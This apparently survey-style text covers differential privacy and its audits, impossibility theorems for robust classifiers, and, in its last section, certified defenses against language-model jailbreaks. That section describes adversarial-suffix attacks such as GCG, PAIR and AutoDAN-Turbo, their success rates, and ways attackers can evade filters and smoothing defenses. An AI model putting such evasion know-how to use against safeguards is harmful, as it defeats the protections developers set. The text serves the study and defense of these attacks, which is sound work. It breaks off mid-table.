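Differential privacy also limits the influence of individual training examples, but its purpose is to keep them secret. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one person's record, and let M be a randomized training program. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible outputs,

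P(M(D) is in A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in A) + δ.

This ε limits how much one person's record can affect the probability of any outcome, and is unrelated to the ε that measures the size of a change to an image. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including the record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. A small positive δ allows for rare outcomes that exceed this limit.

Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person's record was in the data by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who thought the chance was 50% can become at most 73% sure, and one who started at 1% can reach only 2.7%. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if they know every other record, because the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record.

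Later computation cannot weaken the guarantee either, as long as it does not use the private data again. Suppose another program processes the model and prints "yes" for some models. Those models form a set, and the inequality already covers every set of models.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describe the steps:

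1. Pick a random batch of training examples and compute the gradient for each one separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 is divided by 5, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Average the gradients, add Gaussian noise and use the result to update the weights.

Shortening the gradients limits how far one person's record can move their sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Randomized smoothing relies on a similar argument. Every update reveals a little more about the data, so the program has to add up the privacy loss over thousands of steps. The simplest way of adding gives an ε above 10,000 for an accurate network, but a tighter analysis proves an ε below 10 for the same training run.

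Differential privacy also gives a certificate against poisoning. Suppose training is differentially private with δ = 0, and 99% of the models from many random training runs label a picture "cat". Each poisoned example can multiply the 1% chance of another answer by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, that chance is at most 20% after three poisoned examples, so "cat" remains the majority answer, but after four it could reach 55%. With ε = 0.1, "cat" remains the majority answer with up to 39 poisoned examples. The first smoothing certificates used similar inequalities for changes to pixels. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) continues the work on training data.

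### InstaHide, a scheme without a definition

Noise lowers accuracy, so researchers have looked for ways to protect training data with a smaller loss. InstaHide, published in 2020, trains an ordinary network on disguised images. To disguise them, it blends two private images with two to four public ones in random proportions, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. Its designers argued that this was secure, but they had no privacy definition like the inequality above and no proof that an attacker could learn only a limited amount. InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

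The designers published a challenge of 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close copies of all 100. They undid most of the effect of the sign flips by taking the absolute value of every pixel. They trained a neural network to recognize, with 91% accuracy, when two disguised images contained the same private image. They used it to sort the disguised images into groups. Each private image appeared in many blends, so they could solve for the picture that best fit each group. Blending in more images made the attack stronger.

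A separate attack on the code's random number generator revealed the original images, which Carlini and colleagues used to check their reconstructions.

They also proved a limit on every scheme that encodes data before training. If the trained models do even slightly better than chance on a nontrivial task, an attacker can sometimes tell which of two datasets differing in only one example produced the encoding. For n examples, the attacker's advantage over random guessing may be as small as about 1/n. The theorem rules out perfect secrecy but not differential privacy, which allows a limited amount of leakage.

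### Audits of privacy guarantees

A claimed value of ε is easy to test. If an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, the definition requires that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

An auditor trains many models with the record and many without it. If the attack does better than the inequality allows, by more than chance can explain, the claim is false.

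*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, whose designers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art. The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabeled digit with a checkerboard in the corner. They guessed that a model had been trained with the extra digit if its loss on that digit was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it. Under the claimed guarantee, 174 false positives would allow only about 216 true positives. The auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion.

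A bug in the code made it add 4,096 times too little noise. The program divided each example's gradient by the batch size of 4,096 before shortening it, then divided by 4,096 again when calculating how much noise to add. The designers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, but the correct amount makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

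In 2026 Cebere, Erb and colleagues examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations (*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*). Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then changes one record and runs the program again, forcing those steps to return the same outputs. Any other difference between the runs is a leak of private data. The tool also checks whether the input to each noise step changed by more than the limit the programmer declared. For example, if a program doubles a count before adding noise, one extra person changes the result by 2, so noise designed for a change of 1 is too weak.

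The violations varied in kind and severity:

- SmartNoise limited extreme values in the data but then computed its result from the original, unlimited data.
- Synthcity could set the noise to zero.
- MOSTLY AI's engine ran two private calculations on the same column and counted the privacy loss of only one.
- Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training examples, which is itself private if the guarantee covers adding or removing a person. This matters mainly for small datasets.

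The tool found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, Jax Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's library that it tested. This doesn't prove them correct, because another pair of datasets might expose a fault. The 13 violations are a minimum, because the search stopped at the first fault in each program. Most of the faults came from how programmers combined standard components, while the theorems behind those components remained sound. Cebere and colleagues recommend libraries such as OpenDP, which build programs out of checked parts and track the privacy loss automatically.

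### What differential privacy does not promise

Differential privacy hides whether one record was in the data, but not what the data show about people in general. If a hospital's model reveals that a certain job often causes lung disease, an insurer can raise premiums for everyone who does that job, including people whose records the hospital never had.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each photograph is a record and someone contributes 50, an ε of 0.1 per photograph becomes an ε of 5 for that person. Some guarantees cover adding or removing a person, and others cover only replacing one person's data with another's. The noise required can differ by a factor of two between these cases, and Cebere and colleagues found that it is often unclear which one a library uses.

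Even a small δ can permit a serious leak. A program that publishes each record in full with probability 0.00001 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. On a dataset of 60,000 people, the size of MNIST, it would expose at least one person in 45% of runs. DP-SGD doesn't behave like this, but the definition allows programs that do, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

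The guarantee falls furthest short of its name when ε is large. The table shows the most an attacker could achieve under the definition, with δ left out. The middle column is for an attacker who starts with even odds that a person's record was in the data. The last column is for an attacker who wrongly claims a record was in the data for only one in a thousand people whose records were not.

| ε | Best possible accuracy of a guess | Largest share of members identified |
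|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 55% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2.79 | 94% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 is within the range that can be proved for accurate networks, yet it permits almost perfect identification. The actual leakage may be much smaller, and some researchers suspected that the proofs for DP-SGD greatly overstated it. Nasr and colleagues tested this with an attacker who sees every update during training, as a participant may when several organizations train a model together. The measured leakage nearly matched the proven limit, even on ordinary datasets, so the limit cannot be tightened much for this attacker. An attacker who sees only the finished model may learn far less, but a large ε does not guarantee this.

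## Impossibility theorems for robust classifiers

Some theorems provide guarantees for the attacker. They prove that, on certain kinds of data, every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, or that a robust classifier needs too many training examples, too large a model or too much computation. Many of them apply to every possible classifier, whereas the dimension barrier for randomized smoothing limits only one certification method. An attacker can rely on these theorems only where real data meet their premises.

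### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two classes. One class consists of points on a sphere of radius 1, and the other of points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, they proved, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

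Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. With 1% errors and 10,000 dimensions, this is 2.33/100, or 0.023. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so a typical point is very close to an error even though errors are rare.

On a unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 0.01 from zero. If all the errors lie in a cap around one pole, where one coordinate is largest, the cap must extend down to where that coordinate is 0.023 to contain 1% of the sphere. A typical point, whose coordinate is near zero, is therefore only about 0.023 from the cap. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, about 1.27 from a point on the equator. A cap is the best case for the defender because, by an isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which shapes have the smallest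 borders), an error region of any other shape with the same area is at least as close to the average point.

The limit rises slowly as the error rate falls, from 0.023 to 0.048 at an error rate of one in a million. In 500 dimensions, a network trained by Gilmer and colleagues made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a gradient attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. It measures the length of the input and compares it with 1.15, so no change smaller than 0.15 can fool it. One of the networks in the study learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, the same network learned an imperfect boundary and had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

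### From the sphere to other data

The sphere is one example of a space with concentration of measure, meaning that any set containing half of the data lies close to almost all the rest. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that on any data with this property, a classifier with a small constant error rate is vulnerable almost everywhere. Their proof expands the error region a short distance to cover half of the data, then expands it again to cover nearly all of it.

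They applied the same argument to training data. Suppose a learning method trained on m random examples has a small but not negligible chance of some bad outcome, such as misclassifying a particular photograph. An attacker who sees the whole training set can make that outcome almost certain by replacing roughly √m examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, with other correctly labeled ones. They left open whether photographs have the concentration property.

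Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either gets a random image of that class wrong or does so after some change of ℓ2 length at most ε. U measures how tightly the class is packed: it is the highest density of the class, divided by the density it would have if its images were spread evenly over all possible ones. For evenly spread images U is 1, and a change of length 1 then succeeds on at least 99.97% of them. The distance from an all-black to an all-white ImageNet input is 388.

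Real images are far from evenly spread, because neighboring pixels are usually similar. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class filled only the region where each of the 3,072 values stays within half of its range. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 18.4, more than ten times the length of a change of 8/255 to every value. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the formula gives no information even when U is 1, although Shafahi and colleagues derived a tighter version for problems with many classes.

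Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels does not in itself make classifiers easier to fool. If every MNIST pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool all possible classifiers exactly doubles, and so does the ℓ2 length of the image. CIFAR-10 images have about as many values as these enlarged digits, but classifiers for them were much easier to attack, which they attribute partly to the greater variety of the images. They called the question in their title "an ill-posed one" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

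Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth generator produces the images from d random Gaussian numbers. If moving the generator's input by 1 moves the image by at most L, and no class covers more than half of the images, then a change of length 2L is enough to alter the classifier's answer on at least 83% of images. With L = 1 and d = 1,000, the change has length 2, while a typical image has length about 32. The theorem applies to perfect classifiers too, because it counts every change of answer, including those where the true class changes.

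### Measurements on image data

All four proofs are valid, but it is still unclear whether photographs meet their premises. Gilmer and colleagues checked MNIST by looking for a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies far from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, which is closer than the geometry of the data required.

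*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) extended this test to CIFAR-10. The method searches for a region that contains at least 5% of the images and covers as few as possible after expanding by an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The best region it found expanded to cover 18.1% of the test images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used a better search and found one that expanded to only 6.3%. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with about 5% error and 93.7% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network reaches a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

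The search that produced the 93.7% figure ignores the labels, so the figure does not predict what a trained classifier will achieve. The classifier it describes could get the clearest pictures of cats wrong and every ambiguous image right, which no learning method would produce. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) repeated the measurement with error regions restricted to images that people label differently, because real classifiers tend to get those wrong. The estimated limits were much lower. They concluded that ambiguous images may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

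In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) explain why the earlier impossibility theorems might not apply to photographs. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its images packed into a tiny part of the space. They call such data "concentrated", which is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. If a classifier resists changes of size ε, the images it classifies robustly lie at least ε from the edge of the region it assigns to their class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 73% of the volume in three dimensions and about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of it in 3,072.

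A robust classifier exists if the classes are packed tightly into regions that are well separated. Tight packing alone is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues gave an example on the sphere in which one class is so dense around a point that U is infinite. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is then vacuous, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly. Certified classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest that natural images are packed in this way, but their certified radii are small, so they are evidence only for small ε.

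Recent work has extended the geometric argument but has not shown that it applies to photographs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth and any width, but trained networks do not have random weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, but one that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

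### Human vision as a counterexample

The geometric theorems place no conditions on how a classifier works, so they apply to people too. People sometimes mislabel photographs, but small changes to pixels seldom seem to mislead them. If human vision is robust, natural images must violate the theorems' premises. Fawzi and colleagues concluded from their own theorem that, in that case, no smooth generator with many random inputs could accurately model natural images.

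The evidence for human robustness is weaker than it seems. Attackers find adversarial examples for networks by following gradients, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. Humans have therefore shown only empirical robustness against fairly weak attacks, and ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 do reliably mislead them about CIFAR-10 images. The case for human robustness is much stronger for changes too small to see, because a person who cannot tell two pictures apart has no basis for labeling them differently. A change of one brightness step made a network call a panda a gibbon. For changes of that size, human vision is a convincing counterexample to the claim that every classifier of natural images must be fragile.

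### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which this loss is unavoidable. The class y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is a Gaussian random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

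With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by −0.06y changes the mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

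In this setting, no classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. Even if all these errors fall on the 5% of inputs with a misleading strong feature, it must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those inputs. After the attack, an ordinary input looks exactly like a misleading input of the other class, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of the ordinary inputs right. Ordinary inputs are 95% of the total, so the theorem limits robust accuracy to 19%. Extra training data cannot raise this limit.

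The theorem is correct and its bound is tight, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image datasets differ from the data it assumes. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes, leaving out a few duplicated or very noisy images. The smallest distances from test images to training images of another class were somewhat larger.

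| Dataset | Smallest distance | Usual attack limit | Distance divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

If any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. One such classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

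Their measurements don't establish that conclusion, because samples in high dimensions are far apart even when the underlying classes overlap. If 50,000 examples were drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the same 10,000 weak features, any two examples of opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The sample would easily pass the separation test at an attack limit of 0.06, although no classifier for this task is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual images, not the distribution behind them. People still recognize photographs after changes of 8/255, which is better evidence that the classes don't overlap at that distance. Separation fails for some other kinds of data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that five of thirteen datasets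 contained nearly identical examples with different labels.

The training results support Yang and colleagues more directly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 93% accurate under attack on the training images but only 43.5% on test images, which suggests that the network failed to generalize, not that accuracy and robustness conflict. The best networks on RobustBench also became more accurate and more robust between 2018 and 2024. However, robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones of similar design on unaltered images.

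### The number of training examples

Robust networks that generalize badly may need more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness requires more data in a model where each example is its class average plus Gaussian noise, and the two class averages are negatives of each other. At the noise levels they considered, one labeled example is enough for an error rate of at most 1%. But to resist ℓ∞ changes of size ε, any learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples, where d is the number of features, and about ε²√d are enough.

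Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a class average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one example can use its feature values as weights and score a new input by its weighted sum. An input of the same class scores about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the sign of the score gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.25 in the worst direction therefore lowers the score by about 10,200, which flips the prediction more than half the time. If the learner averages 25 examples, most of the noise cancels, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 2,900.

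In this case, the other 24 examples need no human labels, because the classifier built from the first one can label them almost perfectly. Unlabeled data also helped in practice. In 2018, adversarially trained networks correctly classified nearly all CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Extra unlabeled images and, later, many millions of generated ones helped raise the best test figure above 70%, though the networks also grew.

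Generated images match the theorem less closely. If the generator was trained only on the original training set, it is part of the learning method, and the bound already covers it. A gain from such images would mean that earlier methods had not used all the information in the original images.

The bound is proved for Gaussian data, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that it fails in a second model, where every feature is exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can round each feature to the nearer of the two values, which removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why robustness was much easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-10.

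### The size of the model

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) linked robustness to the number of parameters. A model with about as many parameters as training examples can fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly requires d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input values. More precisely, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so fitting it with a small Lipschitz constant would require on the order of 150 million parameters.

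The law assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters and that the parameters are not enormous. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property behind the sphere theorem, or are a mixture of groups that do. Photographs may not meet this condition. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general data, about n parameters may be enough, instead of nd. Its weakest bound on the Lipschitz constant holds for any bounded inputs and grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 that factor is 1.004, which is almost no constraint.

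Even where the law applies, a large model can still be fragile, because the law gives only a necessary condition. The law also concerns how a model fits its training data, so it does not directly limit accuracy under attack on new images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) works on connecting the two, and describes how Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use. The largest networks hold the records for both adversarial training and Lipschitz certificates, which is consistent with the law. But their designers also changed the data and the training methods, so the records do not test the law.

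### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to learn

A robust classifier may exist, and the data may be sufficient to identify it, without any practical way to find it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. They also constructed a task for which a simple linear classifier can be learned quickly and a classifier that resists large changes to the input exists, but no efficient algorithm of a certain type can learn one that resists even small changes.

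That type is the statistical query algorithm, which learns only from approximate averages over the data, not from individual examples. Many standard training methods can work this way, but the restriction leaves open whether some other efficient method would succeed. Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudo-random generator stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string. They constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists, one that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs, but an efficient learner could find it only by breaking the assumption.

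The first of these results needs no unproven assumption, while the second relies on the security of its cryptography. Both show that hard tasks exist, but neither shows that recognizing photographs is one of them. The tasks hide the robust pattern by design, and nothing suggests that the differences between cats and dogs are hidden in a similar way. Adversarial training also produces classifiers that label well over half of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, so existing training methods can learn at least part of the robust pattern in photographs.

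## Jailbreak defenses offered with proofs

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Since 2023, researchers have adapted the methods behind image certificates to prove that certain defenses stop jailbreaks. An image certificate only compares two labels, but a proof about jailbreaks requires a judge that decides whether a prompt or response is harmful. It also requires a limit on what the attacker may type, and text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to an image.

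### Voting over scrambled copies

Some attacks add a string of odd-looking characters, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. One automated attack of this kind, GCG, succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of the suffix's characters could cut both rates to below 1%.

Their defense, SmoothLLM, makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a share q of the characters in each copy with random ones, and runs the model on every copy. A judge marks each response as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority. If each copy defeats the attack with probability α, the defense succeeds with probability

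Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies, at least six must defeat the attack. If α is 0.8, the defense succeeds 98.8% of the time. If α is 0.3, it succeeds only about 8% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k suffix characters have changed and succeeds if fewer have. α is the probability that the random replacements change at least k characters of the suffix. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, α is 0.78 and SmoothLLM with 11 copies stops the attack 98% of the time, but if k is 10, α is 0.39 and it stops the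 attack about 23% of the time.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on k, which the defender can't determine from a prompt. Unlike an image certificate, this theorem covers only attacks that are fragile enough, and the attacker chooses the suffix. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. The formula also ignores the effect of scrambling the request itself and assumes the judge's verdicts are correct.

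SmoothLLM needs N runs of the model for each prompt, and scrambling the prompt makes answers to ordinary questions worse. With 20 copies and q = 5%, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Scrambling characters gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so they attacked a smooth substitute and used the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These suffixes worked no better than those from the ordinary attack, but the substitute may have been a poor approximation of the defense.

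### Attacks that fade gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found no cutoff. As they changed more characters, attack success declined along a curve. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the fitted curve was

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. When the changed characters formed one continuous block, the fitted curve leveled off at 4.3%.

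They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of its suffix have changed. The probability α is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more of the replaced characters fall in the suffix. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 of the 240. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.93. They recommend 10 copies for a success rate of 95%, although the formula gives more than 98% for three copies and more than 99.9% for 10.

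These figures rely on a step that the measurements don't support. The fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts, but the voting formula needs the limit ε to hold for each prompt separately. Suppose one attack prompt in 20 survives any amount of scrambling and the others always fail. The measured ε would be 5%, but voting would never stop the prompts that survive, so the defense would succeed 95% of the time whether it used 10 copies or 10,000. An attacker who found one of those prompts could reuse it.

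Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, and tested only two models, each with seven billion parameters. They note that PAIR, an attack that produces fluent text, needs a larger k than GCG for the same ε. Their certificate is more realistic than the original, but it is based on known attacks, and a new attack may have a different curve.

### Erasing what the attacker added

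*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defense that makes no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It uses a safety filter, a program that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with its last token removed, its last two removed, and so on up to the last d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

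Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 12 tokens to the end of a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the procedure rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the 12 tokens were. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of length 20. The same reasoning applies to all of them, and checking a prompt takes only 21 runs of the filter.

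The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter catches without an attack. Kumar and colleagues could measure this lower bound, called certified accuracy, without running any attacks. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, on 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier they trained for the task, on 120 prompts. Without the procedure, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

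The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 40-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, the filter has to check

- 21 versions if the added tokens are all at the end;
- 611 versions if they form one block anywhere in the prompt;
- about 619 billion versions if they can be scattered.

With DistilBERT, checking a prompt for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants that check only some versions of each prompt. One caught more than 90% of attacked prompts while checking 30% of the versions, but it has no guarantee.

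Each extra version is also another chance to reject a safe prompt by mistake. If each version independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. The measured error was much lower, about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT for additions at the end. DistilBERT probably did well because its training data included shortened safe prompts.

The theorem holds for any filter, however inaccurate, so the certificate doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses in their plain form. Llama 2 missed 8% of the harmful prompts this way. Even a filter that catches 120 out of 120 prompts could have a true miss rate of about 2.5%. These rates also apply only to requests like those in AdvBench. An attacker can reword a request until the filter misses it, and erasing tokens may not help then.

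### An ℓ0 certificate with a faulty condition

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that hides tokens at random instead of scrambling characters. The system keeps k of the N tokens in the user's text, hides the rest from the model, and records whether the model refuses or complies. It repeats this with many random selections and takes a majority vote. The defense also includes training the model to cope with missing tokens. Under its ℓ0 certificate, the vote should stay the same if an attacker replaces up to r tokens.

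The probability that a random selection avoids all r replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

In those selections the model receives the same text as before, so its answer does not change. In the worst case, every other selection switches from refusal to compliance, which lowers the share of refusals by 1 − ρ and raises the share of compliant answers by the same amount. Refusal is certain to keep its majority only if its original lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

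The proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the certification program require only a lead above 1 − 2ρ, which is too low by exactly 1. For example, a model that refuses unless one particular token is present will refuse every selection from an original prompt without that token, so its lead is 1. If the system keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one token, ρ is 0.3 and the theorem requires only a lead above 0.4. But if the replacement is that particular token, it appears in 70% of the selections, and compliance wins the vote. The correct condition requires a lead above 1.4, which is impossible.

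The lead can't exceed 1, so any certificate needs ρ above one half. This gives an upper limit on the radius, which the table compares with the reported values. The last column shows the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
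| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The proof certifies nothing at 70%, the setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend. The paper's text and tables also give different certified accuracies for this setting, 94.1% in one place and 89.4% in another.

Even with the correct condition, the guarantee would cover only token replacements. The threat model includes insertions and deletions, but the proof compares the two prompts position by position, so one token added at the front shifts all the others and can count as a change at every position.

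The defense may still work well in practice. When it kept 70% of the tokens, it reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, as scored by an automated judge. This robustness is empirical and does not depend on the theorem.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, scramble each copy of the prompt and then rewrite it as normal text, for example by correcting spelling or paraphrasing. The rewriting resembles the step in image smoothing that removes noise before classification. A judge, which may be a list of keywords or another language model, then classifies each response as a refusal or not.

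Their theorem states that a majority of N copies will refuse with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy refuses with probability at least

1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

For 10 copies and ε = 0.05, the bound requires each copy to refuse with probability 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but under the exact voting formula, about 0.70 is enough. The larger problem is that the theorem assumes the defense already works on most copies of the attacked prompt and doesn't define a set of permitted attacks.

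They try to justify that premise by assuming that the refusal probability rises by at least Lq when the system scrambles a share q of the prompt. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how much the probability can change and can't guarantee that it rises at all.

Their experiments are more informative. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Vicuna. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo produce fluent prompts, and the adaptive version of PAIR targets the defended system directly. The last column shows the share of harmless prompts on which the model followed instructions about the form of its answer.

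| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | – | 80 | 38.1 |
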